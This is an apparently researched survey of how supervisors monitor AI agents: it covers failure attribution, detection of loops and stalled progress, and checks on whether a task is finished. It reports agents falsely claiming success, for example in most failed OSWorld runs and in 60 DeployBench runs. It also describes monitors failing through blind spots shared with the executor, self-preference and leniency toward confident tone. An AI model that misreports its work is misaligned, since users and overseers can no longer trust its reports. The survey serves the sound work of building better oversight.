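| Who&When | DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% | 71.7% |
| Who&When Pro, text | Whole log at once | 67.4% | 69.7% | 89.3% |
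| Who&When Pro, text | DeFA | 85.4% | 80.3% | 95.3% |

Who&When Pro is a larger benchmark in which researchers inserted errors into runs. The same model, reading the whole log at once, found 70% of the faulty steps there and 18% in the original Who&When. Inserted errors are probably easier to spot than the ones agents make on their own, so the original is likely the better guide to real runs.

DeFA's 35-point lead in finding the exact step on Who&When shrinks to three points if a guess within three steps counts as correct. A single reading may therefore work almost as well when the supervisor only has to locate the error roughly, but undoing a particular step requires the more careful analysis. The three-step margin is generous, however, because the logs from the automatically generated systems have at most ten steps. DeFA needed almost nine model calls per run and found only 17.2% of the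 faulty steps in runs of 33 to 130 steps.

Much of the remaining difficulty is in choosing between candidate steps. DeFA's final candidates included the correct step in 83.2% of runs, but the model chose it in only 52.7%.

*ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids written analysis. It runs each trace through a language model and trains a small network on the model's hidden states, the numbers the model computes as it processes the text. The raw states barely distinguished faulty steps from others. After training, ReCast's first choice of faulty step was right more often than any compared method's on four benchmarks. It led by 5.65 percentage points on the automatically generated part of Who&When and by 9.19 points on the hand-built part. Deng and colleagues didn't include ReCast in their comparison, so it is unclear which method is better. ReCast also uses the complete trace, including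 the steps after the error.

All of these tests use runs known to have failed. *CatchBench* (2026) contrasts this with live prediction, where a monitor must keep false alarms within a limit. A supervisor first has to decide whether there is an error at all, and a method that always names a faulty step would name one even in a run without errors.

The correct answer is sometimes debatable, too. Zhang and colleagues' annotators were unsure about 15–30% of their own labels. Chen and colleagues place the decisive step later if another component was supposed to catch the mistake and missed it. If a supervisor had reviewed the flight run after step 4 and approved the Saturday hold, they would blame the review rather than the hold. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a failure often has several reasonable attributions, and that sampling a model's answer many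 times can recover them. Some of DeFA's "wrong" steps may therefore be defensible.

### When both run on the same model

The supervisor and the executor often run on the same model, as in GameBoyWorlds and most of the SupervisorAgent tests. This is convenient, but if the model misreads a page while acting as the executor, it may misread it again while acting as the supervisor.

A hypothetical example shows how much weaknesses shared by the executor and supervisor can matter. Suppose the executor makes a serious error in 20% of runs and the supervisor misses a fifth of these errors, regardless of their cause. Undetected errors then remain in 4% of runs. If half of the errors instead come from a shared weakness, and the supervisor misses all of those and a fifth of the rest, undetected errors remain in 12% of runs.

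A supervisor can help even when it runs on the same model as the executor. In tests of GameBoyWorlds with Gemma-4-31B, the full supervisor beat an executor working alone in 19 of 27 comparisons and lost in five, all on *Deja Vu 2*, where no version of the system completed more than 14.7% of the tasks. Shared weaknesses could explain the losses, since models in the benchmark often misread the screen, and a supervisor that also misreads it will give poor hints. Or the game may have been too hard for any supervisor to make a difference. Ashok and colleagues always used one model for both roles, so we can't tell from their results which explanation is right.

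Models may also judge their own work too generously. They tend to favour their own judgements, and those of models from the same family, even after researchers account for real differences in quality, possibly because they favour a familiar style. A supervisor with this bias would tend to accept flawed work, which is common. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on Epoch AI's tasks, and none met the institute's standard for its employees.

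The small model from Suvarna and colleagues that approved nearly all of its own failed attempts looks like a case of self-preference. A larger model graded those attempts better, but it differed in capability as well as authorship, so self-preference may not be the cause.

Using a different model for the supervisor should make it less likely to repeat the executor's mistakes, although models trained on similar data may still make similar ones. Whichever model it uses, the supervisor may also adopt an error it reads in the executor's reasoning, such as "Friday is 12 December". To reduce this risk, the system could have the supervisor work out the date from the user query before it sees that reasoning. Checking a date doesn't require a language model, since a few lines of ordinary code can look up Friday in a calendar and compare it with the date in the tool call.

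## Detecting loops and stalled progress

Ordinary code can also catch the simplest loops by comparing each tool call with earlier ones. Detection is harder when the executor varies its actions, and hardest when every action is new but none brings the task closer to completion.

### Exact repetition

*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) lists "doom loop detection" among the safety checks of OpenDev, an open-source coding agent. A simple way to build such a check is to fingerprint every tool call. The software writes out the tool's name and arguments in a fixed order and hashes the text into a short fingerprint. Identical calls produce identical fingerprints, so the software can find repeats without calling a model. For example, a detector could keep the last 20 fingerprints and warn the executor when the same one appears for the third time. If the executor makes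 the call again, the detector could pause the run until the user approves it.

A window of 20 calls also catches an executor that alternates between two calls. SupervisorAgent's rule would miss the alternation because it requires five identical calls in a row.

The fingerprint has to include the arguments, because the tool's name alone doesn't show what the agent did. In *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling*, Yang, Liu and Sun (2026) tested several loop detectors in a pilot study with two models and 30 Python bugs. One detector, which looked for recurring sequences of tool names, found only three loops in one model's unassisted runs and four in the other's. They concluded that names alone can't be used to distinguish sensible iteration from a loop. An agent that edits a file, runs the tests and edits the file again produces the same sequence of names whether or not it is getting closer to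 a fix.

Acting on the second identical call is probably too early. In the same pilot, DeepSeek-V4-Pro made the same call twice in a row only three times without assistance, and each time it did something else at the next step. When it received a reminder after the second call, it did something else at the next step in 19 of 26 cases. Yang and colleagues therefore raised the threshold to three identical calls.

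Three unassisted cases are very little evidence. *CANDID* (Lee and Choi, 2026) provides better evidence from small models that operate a desktop computer by looking at screenshots and issuing clicks and keystrokes. Qwen3-VL-8B completed 32.82% of the tasks without loop detection, 33.04% when the detector reacted to the second similar action, and 34.84% when it waited for the third. Waiting for the fourth or fifth made almost no further difference.

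Some calls should not be repeated even once. A detector that waited for a third payment would not stop the flight executor from paying for the same seat twice. The software should compare such calls with earlier ones before running them.

### Reasonable repetition

Successful runs contain plenty of repetition, as the failure counts from 2026 showed. A detector therefore also needs to look at what the call returned:

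| Situation | Call | Result | Sensible verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paging through a long document with "page down" | Same | New text | Continue |
| Checking whether an airline has confirmed a payment | Same | "Pending" each time | Continue until a deadline |
| Retrying after a network timeout | Same | Same error | Continue for a few attempts |
| Repeating a flight search that has already finished | Same | Same fares | Intervene |

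Adding a hash of the result to the fingerprint solves the paging problem. It also keeps step 2 of the flight run from being flagged as a repeat, because the same search returned more airlines. It doesn't help with polling, which means repeatedly checking whether something has finished, because the result stays the same until the wait is over. A deadline works better there than a limit on the number of checks, since ten checks could take ten seconds or an hour. Hashing results can also hide a loop. If a web page displays the current time, its hash changes at every visit even though the executor learns nothing new.

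A retry suggests stalled progress if the agent has changed nothing since the last attempt. ToolPulse, a monitoring system built by Yang and colleagues, raises an alarm when a tool fails again with the same error and the agent has not changed the program or its environment in between. Kimi-K3, a language model used as a judge, labeled 110 of 154 such alarms valid.

An agent may not need a supervisor's help even when an error is real. In one pilot task, the testing package pytest was missing, and the unassisted agent installed it. The agent that received reminders about its errors first tried to write alternative code, and installed pytest only after several more failures.

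### Repetition that varies in form

An executor can be stuck without making the same call twice. It may click an unresponsive button again a few pixels to the left, or reword a search that has already failed.

ToolPulse has two detectors for such cases. One labels each call by its purpose and outcome, such as "search", "edit" or "test run with failure", and raises an alarm when the same sequence of labels occurs three times in a row. The other turns each step into numbers, including the length of the agent's reasoning, hashes of the tool name and arguments, the output length, the running time and whether an error occurred. It divides the latest steps into three consecutive blocks and raises an alarm if all three are similar.

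In 1,080 bug-fixing runs across three programming languages, the label detector raised only 48 alarms, and Kimi-K3 rated 29 of them valid (60%). The similarity detector raised 1,841 alarms, of which 1,134 were rated valid (62%). More than half of the similarity detector's alarms came from one of ToolPulse's four versions, which often raised an alarm at many steps in a row. In the other three versions, 502 of 717 alarms were rated valid (70%).

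Better detection might not lead to more solved tasks, because an agent that stops repeating itself still has to find a solution. Three models each attempted the same 90 bugs. Of these 270 attempts, 101 succeeded without assistance, and between 99 and 105 succeeded with ToolPulse, depending on the version.

CANDID uses simple rules to find possible loops and then a model to confirm them. The rules compare the proposed action with recent ones, usually the last five. They flag it if:

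- it would be the third action of the same type at nearly the same place on the screen
- it would be the third scroll or wait
- it would be the third identical text entry or key press
- the model's last two responses were identical and the proposed action is of the same type as a recent one
- it would complete a repeated cycle of two to four actions.

These rules also flag a lot of normal behaviour, such as scrolling through a long page, so the model reviews each flagged action. It receives the task, the current screenshot, the recent steps and the proposed action. It describes what has visibly changed, decides whether the agent is in a loop, and recommends keeping or switching the approach. The prompt leaves out the rule's reason for flagging the action so that the model reaches its own conclusion.

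If the model confirms the loop or recommends switching, CANDID samples four possible next actions. It removes any that would continue the loop and has the model choose among the rest. If no valid alternative remains, the agent takes its original action. In one case, an agent kept pressing Ctrl+V although the clipboard was empty, but another action sampled from the same model was to type the address directly.

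Lee and Choi tested CANDID on 361 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop work. The results for Qwen3-VL-8B best isolate the effect of loop recovery, because Lee and Choi left out CANDID's separate completion check for this model. Qwen3-VL-8B's success rate rose by two percentage points with both a 50-step and a 100-step limit.

With a larger model, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, loop recovery started on 27% of all steps and in 192 tasks, of which the agent completed only 34. Many of these tasks were probably too hard for the model anyway. OSWorld doesn't record which steps belong to a loop, so it is unclear how often the confirmation was right, especially as the model was judging its own run.

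### Comparing the run with its goal

Repetition detectors miss some kinds of stagnation. For instance, an executor can read the baggage rules of one airline after another and make no progress without ever repeating a call. To notice that it is stuck, a supervisor has to compare the run with its goal.

Magentic-One, a multi-agent system that Microsoft released in 2024, used a language model to detect loops and stalled progress. Its lead agent kept a "progress ledger" that recorded whether the request was satisfied, whether the team was repeating itself, whether it was making progress, which agent should act next, and what that agent should do. A counter went up when the team was looping or not progressing. Once the counter passed a small threshold, the lead agent reconsidered the facts and wrote a new plan. The counter allowed for occasional unproductive steps, but detecting them still depended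 on the model's overall assessment of the run.

Zou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *ProLoop*, break that judgement into smaller ones. Their system controls robots, mostly simulated ones doing household tasks. A language model turns each subgoal into a list of conditions, and a small trained classifier compares each condition with the known state of the environment. If the subgoal is to heat a mug, the condition "mug is heated" can be in one of three states:

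- *supported*, if the evidence establishes that the mug is hot
- *unresolved*, if its temperature is unknown
- *contradicted*, if the record describes it as cooled.

A fixed rule then determines the verdict. If any condition is contradicted, or the last action was invalid, the executor receives a prompt to correct course. If all conditions are supported, the system moves on to the next subgoal. Otherwise the executor continues.

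In the flight run, "the seat is for 11 December" would be unresolved after step 3 and contradicted after step 4, when the executor held a seat for the 12th. ProLoop's rule would immediately call for a correction, but a loop detector would find nothing wrong.

ProLoop with Qwen3-14B completed 96.52% of 134 tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation, compared with 83.58% for an agent using ReAct, the standard cycle of reasoning and acting. ProLoop averaged 10 steps, and the ReAct agent averaged 15. The trained classifier seems to matter a great deal, because success fell to 86.57% when Zou and colleagues had a language model judge the same conditions instead. But household tasks suit this method, because a few fields, such as location and temperature, describe most of what matters. The conditions for a good research report would be harder to list.

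ProLoop's rule can also miss a stalled executor. While the executor keeps reading baggage rules, it neither contradicts nor completes any condition, so every condition stays unresolved and the verdict is always *continue*. A counter like Magentic-One's could catch this by triggering a new plan when no condition has changed for several steps.

### Measuring new information

Stagnation is easier to measure in research agents, because researchers can count the relevant documents an agent has found. Soudani, Lingg and colleagues (2026), in *When Deep Research Agents Stagnate*, did this for seven agents on three sets of questions. The largest set, BrowseComp-Plus, has 830 short-answer questions and a fixed collection of 100,000 documents. To see when an agent could already have answered, they also prompted it for an answer at each step, in a separate branch that left the original run unchanged.

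On all three sets, the agents found most of their relevant documents early and then mainly retrieved documents they had already seen. On BrowseComp-Plus, four of the seven agents came close to their final accuracy after several steps but kept searching. GLM-4.7 and Tongyi-DR improved gradually throughout, and AgentCPM-Explore tended to stop once it had the answer. In one run, the answer was available at step 8, but the agent didn't give it until step 23.

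Their remedy is the Retrieval-Aware Agent Controller (RAAC), a supervisor that computes four signals after each search:

| Signal | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria coverage | Cov*ₜ* = (1/\|*C*\|) Σ *W*(*c*, *t*) | How much of the question the evidence covers |
| Document novelty | Nov*ₜ* = \|*Dₜ* \ *D*₁:*ₜ*₋₁\| / \|*Dₜ*\| | Share of retrieved documents that are new |
| Query diversity | Div*ₜ* = 1 − cos(*eₜ*, *eₜ*₋₁) | How much the search query has changed |
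| Similarity to the question | Sim*ₜ* = cos(*eₜ*, *eₓ*) | Whether the search is still on topic |

Here *C* is the set of criteria in the question, and *W* is 1 for a fully covered criterion, 0.5 for a partly covered one and 0 for an uncovered one. *Dₜ* is the set of documents retrieved at step *t*, and *D*₁:*ₜ*₋₁ contains those retrieved earlier. The vectors *eₜ* and *eₓ* are embeddings of the current query and the user's question. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, and the cosine of two embeddings is close to 1 when the texts are similar.

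Suppose a question has three criteria, and the documents so far cover one fully, one partly and one not at all. Coverage is then (1 + 0.5 + 0)/3 = 0.5. The latest search returned five documents, one of them new, so novelty is 1/5 = 0.2. The cosine similarity between the last two queries is 0.95, so diversity is 1 − 0.95 = 0.05. The cosine similarity between the current query and the question is 0.7, so the search is still on topic.

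A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, makes the decision based on these signals. It receives their current and recent values and a list of its own past actions, but not the full trace. The prompt contains no numerical thresholds. The model is instructed to rely mainly on novelty, to use the similarity of successive queries as supporting evidence, and to consult coverage when deciding between intervening and stopping. Similarity to the question matters only if it becomes very low.

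The model can choose one of three actions:

- *Continue* leaves the run alone. This is the default while the agent is finding new documents.
- *Intervene* is for a sustained fall in novelty. A separate model call works out why the search is stuck and writes a substantially different query. The system runs that query and adds the reasoning, query and results to the agent's history.
- *Stop* requires novelty near zero over many steps, after several interventions have failed. The agent must then answer from what it has found.

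In the worked example, the controller would normally choose *continue* after a single novelty score of 0.2. If novelty stayed that low and the queries remained similar, it should intervene, because one criterion is not yet covered.

One question was to identify an actress who was prosecuted with her husband for producing a play in the early 1970s. Without RAAC, the agent made 89 rounds of mostly generic searches and gave no answer. With RAAC, the first intervention suggested looking in Turkey, which didn't help. The second suggested Greece under the military junta, and that search returned five relevant documents at once. The agent named Tzeni Karezi after 13 rounds.

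### How much RAAC helped

On BrowseComp-Plus, RAAC reduced the average number of searches across seven agents from about 44 to 30 and raised average accuracy from 31.2% to 34.5%. Much of both changes came from Tongyi-DR, which made 44 fewer searches and gained 10 percentage points. On average, the other six agents made nine fewer searches and gained about two points.

The controller may also have helped by bringing in a stronger model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the new queries for all seven agents, five of which ran on much smaller models. The other two, ReAct and WebWeaver, already ran on Sonnet, so they are the fairer test. Their accuracy rose by 3.4 and 3.5 points, and they made 10 and 24 fewer searches, respectively.

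Soudani and colleagues also ran the controller with different sets of signals, all of which included similarity to the question. The averages below are calculated from their results for the seven agents on BrowseComp-Plus.

| Signals | Accuracy | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|
| No controller | 31.2% | 44.4 |
| Novelty, coverage and diversity | 34.5% | 30.5 |
| Novelty and diversity | 33.6% | 28.0 |
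| Coverage and diversity | 28.0% | 15.1 |
| Novelty alone | 31.5% | 23.8 |
| Diversity alone | 34.3% | 41.6 |

The paper concludes that novelty is the most important signal, because the version with only coverage and diversity did much worse. But diversity alone was almost as accurate as the full set of signals, while saving only three searches. Novelty alone saved 21 searches and barely changed accuracy. Novelty therefore seems useful mainly for deciding when to stop, and the accuracy gain probably comes from redirecting repetitive searches.

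Using coverage without novelty made the agents stop far too early, probably because the prompt treats partly covered criteria as a reason to stop, even though more searching would often help when evidence is partial. Coverage also depends on good criteria. BrowseComp-Plus questions state them explicitly, but on the other two sets a model had to infer them, and RAAC generally found more relevant documents without the coverage signal.

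RAAC can stop too early even with its usual signals. On NeuCLIR, a set of 74 broader research topics, it halved AgentCPM-Explore's searches, but the share of relevant documents the agent found fell from 52.1% to 42.5%. In a BrowseComp-Plus run about the short film *Lipstick*, the agent had essentially found the answer and was running one last check. The check returned nothing new, so RAAC stopped the run, and the final response did not name the film. Without RAAC, the agent answered correctly.

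A controller can also let a failing search run too long. An agent that had identified the actor Edward Norton kept looking for the university that a film director had attended, a fact missing from the document collection. RAAC suggested one new direction after another for about 30 rounds before it stopped the run. The agent answered correctly after 63 rounds, compared with 32 without RAAC. The controller could tell from low novelty that the search was failing, but not that the fact was missing from the collection.

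### Step limits and unbounded loops

A step limit ends any run that goes on too long, including loops that no detector recognises. OpenDev has one as a last resort. According to Bui, an OpenDev run otherwise ends when the agent replies without calling a tool, calls a completion tool, or uses up its allowance for recovering from errors.

However, the limit stops loops late. If an executor starts looping at step 5 and the limit is 50, it wastes 45 steps and may send the same email 45 times. A low limit cuts off slow but productive runs, and raising the limit doesn't necessarily help. When Lee and Choi doubled it from 50 to 100 steps without CANDID, the success rates of their three models changed by +0.1, +0.6 and −1.2 percentage points.

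Many agent frameworks, including LangChain, LangGraph, CrewAI and the OpenAI Agents SDK, have built-in limits. But *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers may leave a limit out, switch it off or put it in the wrong place. For example, a developer may allow each subagent ten turns but set no limit on how often a reviewing agent can send the work back. The system then keeps running even though each subagent stays within its limit.

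Their tool, IAL-Scan, looks for such mistakes in an agent's source code before the agent runs. It maps the paths by which a model call, tool call or handover between agents can lead back to itself. It then checks whether each path repeats something costly or keeps adding to the agent's memory, and whether an effective limit covers the whole path. A language model filters the results.

IAL-Scan reported 74 possible unbounded loops in 6,549 public Python projects. Manual review confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects. The most common type, with 17 cases, was a retry without a limit. For example, when the model returned an empty output, an assistant published by NVIDIA added "Respond with a real output" to the conversation and called the model again. The loop might never run for long, since the model usually produces some text, but nothing in the code guarantees that it will end.

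The 47 projects are under 1% of those scanned, but this is a minimum. Hou and colleagues found seven more unbounded loops when they checked the results of two other methods. Their tool also filters out ordinary paging loops and misses stalls that show only in what the agent's actions mean. For example, the executor reading baggage rules would pass the scan as long as its step limit worked.

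## Deciding whether the task is finished

When the executor proposes to end the run, a supervisor, unlike a step limit, has to judge whether the task is done. The supervisor can cause premature termination by accepting too early, or make the executor continue needlessly by refusing when the task is already finished.

An executor can also stop too late because it doesn't propose to stop when it could. *Diagnosing with Insights* counts a termination miss only if the agent keeps acting after it has given its final answer. This definition excludes the research agent that could have answered at step 8 but answered at step 23. To catch such a delay, a supervisor has to check for completion during the run, as RAAC does when it decides whether to stop a search.

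### What a stricter check costs

A supervisor that rejected every claim of completion would prevent runs from ending early, but it would also keep finished runs from ending. Lee and Choi tested less extreme rules in CANDID, their system for desktop agents. When the agent proposes to finish, CANDID samples four more actions from the same model in the same situation. Under the majority rule, the run ends if most of the samples also propose to finish. Under the unanimous rule, it ends only if all four do.

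These are the results for OpenCUA-7B, a small model trained for computer use, on 361 OSWorld tasks with a limit of 100 steps:

| Rule | Success rate | False claims of completion | Runs that hit the step limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every claim | 26.1% | 241 | 19 |
| Majority | 27.2% | 232 | 29 |
| Unanimous | 30.6% | 172 | 65 |

The unanimous rule prevented about 70 false claims of completion, but most of those runs failed anyway. Only about 16 more tasks succeeded, and 45 more runs hit the step limit. The rule was still worthwhile because this model falsely claimed completion on two thirds of the tasks. A model that rarely makes false claims would benefit less, and the rule could still wrongly keep its finished runs from ending.

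### AgentFlow's one-bit verdict

*In-the-Flow Agentic System Optimization for Effective Planning and Tool Use* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes AgentFlow, a system that uses tools to answer questions. A planner picks the next sub-goal and tool, another module runs the tool, a verifier decides whether to stop, and a generator writes the answer. The verifier is the supervisor here, and the planner and the module that runs the tool together are the executor.

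Let *q* be the user query, *Mₜ* the memory before turn *t*, *aₜ* the planner's action and *eₜ* the tool's result. The verifier then returns a signal that is either 0 or 1:

*vₜ* ~ *V*(*vₜ* | *q*, *eₜ*, *Mₜ*).

The symbol ~ means that the signal is a random draw. A language model produces it, so the same input can lead to different verdicts. If *vₜ* = 0, a fixed function adds the turn to the memory and the planner takes another turn:

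*Mₜ*₊₁ = *f*(*Mₜ*, *aₜ*, *eₜ*, *vₜ*).

The loop ends when the verifier judges the evidence sufficient (*vₜ* = 1) or when the turn budget runs out. In both cases, the generator writes an answer from the query and the memory. The user therefore gets an answer even if the verifier never judged the evidence sufficient, and may not be able to tell this from the answer alone.

Read literally, the formulas update the memory only when *vₜ* = 0, so the result that completed the task would never reach the generator. However, the paper's example of a memory includes the final turn, so the software presumably adds it.

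The verifier's prompt contains the query, the memory and descriptions of the tools. The verifier must check whether the collected information covers every part of the query, whether results contradict each other, whether anything is ambiguous or possibly invented, and whether an unused tool could supply what is missing. It must end its reply with "Conclusion: STOP" or "Conclusion: CONTINUE". If it chooses CONTINUE, it must also name the missing information and suggest tools.

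This design comes from *OctoTools* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), an earlier system that shares three authors with AgentFlow. After every command, a "context verifier" checked whether all sub-goals were complete and whether anything was still ambiguous. If the problem was solved, a separate summarizer wrote the answer, a division of work that AgentFlow keeps.

The weakness is that *v* uses one bit to represent both whether the latest result is valid and whether the memory is sufficient. In the flight run, *v* should be 0 after step 3, because the executor has found a flight but hasn't booked it. It should also be 0 after step 4, when the executor has put the wrong seat on hold. Because the two values are the same, the planner can't use *v* to detect that the run needs correcting after step 4. It is also unclear what *v* should be if the memory already holds the answer and one last, unnecessary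 search returns an error.

The verifier's written review can fill part of this gap. AgentFlow stores the review in memory, and the planner's prompt includes the earlier steps from that memory. A review that points out the wrong date could lead to a correction, but the loop doesn't require the planner to act on it.

Training AgentFlow raised its average accuracy on six benchmarks by 17.2 percentage points, from 38.5%. Li and colleagues trained only the planner and left the verifier, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, unchanged, so the gain doesn't measure the verifier's performance.

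Their test of the turn budget is more informative about stopping. Raising the limit from 3 to 10 turns improved accuracy on all four benchmarks tested, so the lower limit had evidently cut off useful work. The average number of turns rose from 2.4 to 5.4 on GAIA, but only from 1.6 to 1.9 on the AIME 2024 mathematics problems. With the higher limit, the verifier ended many runs well before 10 turns, but it is unknown how many of those it ended too early.

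### Separating missing evidence from an unwritten answer

An executor that hasn't answered yet may need another tool call, or it may already have everything it needs. Zheng, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLoop*, built a verifier that distinguishes the two. It reads the request, the current draft of the answer and a condensed summary of the tool results, and returns five values:

- whether the answer is complete
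- which evidence is missing
- whether the agent needs another tool call
- how confident the verifier is
- a status, such as "ok", "answer incomplete" or "tool conflict".

A controller then chooses among three actions. If evidence is missing or contradictory, the agent continues. If the evidence is there but the answer is incomplete, the agent writes the answer from what it has. If the answer is complete and no tool call is needed, the run can end. If the user in the flight run had asked only for the price of the cheapest direct flight on Friday, the controller should have told the agent to write the answer after step 2, because the search had already returned the fare.

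The controller also compares the latest tool calls and results with those of the previous round. If they are nearly the same, further planning is probably pointless. But two similar rounds end the planning only if the verifier also marks the answer as complete, so an agent that keeps getting the same useless result doesn't count as finished.

Zheng and colleagues compared the verifier's decisions with human labels on 96 requests, chosen to include many difficult ones. Precision was 0.84 and recall was 0.91. If "complete" is the positive class, about one in six of the verifier's approvals was premature, and it failed to approve about one in eleven complete answers. Checking took at most 3.6% of total running time.

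Switching off AgentLoop's completion control made runs longer and less accurate. On ToolBench, a set of requests that require several tools, the average run grew from 3.4 to 7.4 rounds and accuracy fell from 94% to 61%. On a set of multi-step workflows, runs grew from 4.2 to 6.9 rounds and accuracy fell from 95% to 58%. But the change also removed the step that turns collected evidence into an answer. Without that step, an agent may return fragments of tool output, so the verifier's stopping decisions may explain only part of the drop in accuracy.

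### Checking the parts and the whole

*Agentic Lybic* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) checks completion at two levels. In this desktop system, a manager splits the request into subtasks and workers carry them out. An evaluator reviews progress every five steps and whenever a worker reports that it is finished or stuck. It can mark the subtask as done, send it back for a new plan, let the worker continue, or call for more information.

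When all subtasks are done, the evaluator compares the combined result with the user's original request. This final check has five outcomes:

| Outcome | What happens next |
|---|---|
| Passed | The run ends successfully |
| Failed | The manager makes a new plan |
| Pending | The system carries out the additional work that the check found |
| Error | The run ends because the check itself failed |
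| Impossible | The run ends without a claim of success |

The final check matters because a plan can leave out part of the task. Suppose the manager splits the flight request into finding a flight, booking it and writing a confirmation email. The workers can complete all three subtasks without sending the email.

Agentic Lybic completed 57.07% of OSWorld tasks, compared with 56.39% for the next best system listed. The gap is two or three tasks out of 361, and the scores measure whole systems, so they are weak evidence about the evaluator.

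Guo and colleagues also dispute some of the recorded failures. In one task, their agent calculated the correct wages but showed two decimal places where the benchmark required four. In another, it converted a presentation into a video, although the benchmark had classified the task as impossible. Some of the completion claims counted as false on OSWorld may be disputable in the same way.

### Demanding evidence for every requirement

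AgentFlow's prompt lets the model decide how much evidence is enough. *VLAA-GUI* (Han, Tu and colleagues, 2026) uses a far more explicit completion check for desktop agents. At the first step, the executor rewrites the request as one to three conditions visible on screen, such as a file name in a folder. It reviews them at every step and may propose to finish only when all of them hold and the screen has stopped changing.

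A separate call to the same model then judges the claim. The judge receives the original instruction, since the executor's conditions may omit a requirement, along with the current screenshot and the recent steps. Its prompt demands direct evidence for every requirement:

- For a side effect such as saving or sending, there must be visible confirmation.
- An exact value must be readable. A patch that looks green doesn't prove that its colour code is #00FF00.
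- If the executor used a workaround, the result must be equivalent to what the user asked for.
- If the trace contains errors or wrong values, the task is incomplete regardless of how the screen looks.

According to the prompt, wrong refusals are preferable to wrong approvals. The software also changes an approval into a refusal if the judge lists missing steps or uses a phrase such as "not sure".

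In one task, the user wanted to turn a barely visible slide number red. The executor changed the colour in one of the presentation's master slides and claimed to be finished. The judge refused because the number was still grey and the file unsaved. After looking up a tutorial, the executor found a second master slide, changed it too and again claimed to be finished. The number was now red, but the judge refused because the file was still unsaved. It accepted after the executor pressed Ctrl+S.

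Han and colleagues measured the effect by removing both the list of conditions and the judge. These are their results on OSWorld:

| Model | Step limit | Success without check | Success with check | False claims without check | False claims with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50 | 68.5% | 71.1% | 98 | 86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 68.8% | 71.7% | 105 | 91 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 15 | about 54% | 43.2% | 63 | 28 |
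| Gemini 3 Flash | 50 | 66.0% | 63.1% | 97 | 72 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 67.3% | 68.8% | 102 | 100 |

With Sonnet, the check reduced false claims and raised the success rate by almost three points. With Gemini and a limit of 15 steps, it prevented 35 false claims but led to about 41 fewer successes. This is probably because the extra checking uses up steps, and Gemini needed more steps for the tasks themselves. On a sample of 60 tasks, adding the check to a simpler version of the system raised the average number of actions from 17 to 27.

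The check's effect depends on more than the step limit. On WindowsAgentArena, a set of 154 Windows tasks, the check raised Gemini's success rate from 51.3% to 60.4% with a 50-step limit, the same limit at which it did harm on OSWorld. A developer would have to test the check on the intended tasks with the intended limit.

It also leaves most of the problem unsolved. At 100 steps, Sonnet still falsely claimed to have finished the task in 92% of its failed runs, and Gemini did so in 86%.

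Lee and Choi adapted the judge for Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, a smaller model that also acted as the executor. The success rate fell slightly, from 35.3% to 34.2%. CANDID reached 38.8%, although that figure includes its loop recovery. By Lee and Choi's count, the adapted judge rejected only 17 of 112 false claims (15%), while the unanimous rule rejected 36 of 137 (26%). The judge was prompted to be extremely strict, but a model that can't recognise unfinished work will approve it anyway. When the judge did refuse, the executor often failed to find a next step, and in 73% of cases it repeated its claim.

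This was an adaptation of VLAA-GUI, and the result may not apply to stronger models. But it shows that a strict prompt is not enough to make the check strict.

### Better evidence instead of more suspicion

A judge can also be too lenient and too strict at once. In *When May an Agent Stop?*, Liu (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the full traces of synthetic data tasks, many with planted faults such as a missing part of the answer or data for the wrong date. The model approved 56 of 288 faulty cases and failed to approve 18 of 36 correct ones. With a stricter prompt, it would probably approve fewer faulty cases but also fewer correct ones.

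Agents' confident tone may be one reason supervisors approve failed tasks. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) reports that agents on tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, sound confident whether or not their actions succeeded, and that LLM judges treat this confidence as evidence of success. On AppWorld, which tests agents on everyday apps, false claims of success made up 75.8% of failures among agents that explicitly signal completion. These claims were more common on easier tasks, where agents declared success after little exploration.

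Liu's alternative, Evidence-Carrying Termination, takes the final decision away from the language model. A contract written in advance lists every part the answer must contain and what each part must cover. To finish, the agent submits a certificate that links each claim to a tool result and names any calculation it used. An ordinary program then checks that the result exists, that the tool call succeeded, and that the data cover the right subject and dates, and it repeats any calculation. If any check fails, the run continues and the agent learns why.

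The program made neither error in the 288 faulty and 36 correct cases. Liu then tested it in live runs on new tasks, 66 starting from an unfinished state and 66 from a finished one. The program ended none of the unfinished runs early and wrongly prolonged none of the finished ones, while the LLM judge ended 18 unfinished runs early and wrongly prolonged 21 finished ones. On average, the program's runs took 0.9 more turns and about 4,650 more tokens than those of a simpler controller.

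These results are probably better than the method would achieve in ordinary use, because Liu designed most of the faults around requirements that the program checks. Someone also has to write the contract. For a flight booking, it could require a date of 11 December, a price below $300 and an email with the status "sent". If the contract left out the email, the program would approve a run that never sent one. It would be much harder to specify in advance what a complete research report contains.

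### Coding agents

Coding agents often keep a to-do list. If the agent tries to finish while items are open, the software can keep it running and remind it of them. This check takes almost no compute and needs no second model. However, the agent usually writes the list itself, so it can omit a requirement or tick off an item that isn't done.

Tests are better evidence because the result comes from running the program, but the agent may choose the wrong test. *DeployBench* (2026) tests whether agents can get the software from research papers working. In 102 of 181 failed runs, the agent ended the run itself, and in 60 of these it reported success. GPT-5.3-Codex, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro ran a meaningful check before stopping in all 32 of the failed runs that they ended themselves. But these checks tested the wrong thing, missed a requirement of the task or were weaker than the benchmark's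 own test. A supervisor should therefore look at what a test covers as well as whether it passed, or the user should choose the test before the run starts.

Agents were much more reliable when they admitted that their work was incomplete than when they claimed success. When an agent on *DeployBench* stopped and reported partial success, the result passed the benchmark's test in only 1 of 33 cases. A supervisor can usually believe such an admission without the checking that a claim of success needs.

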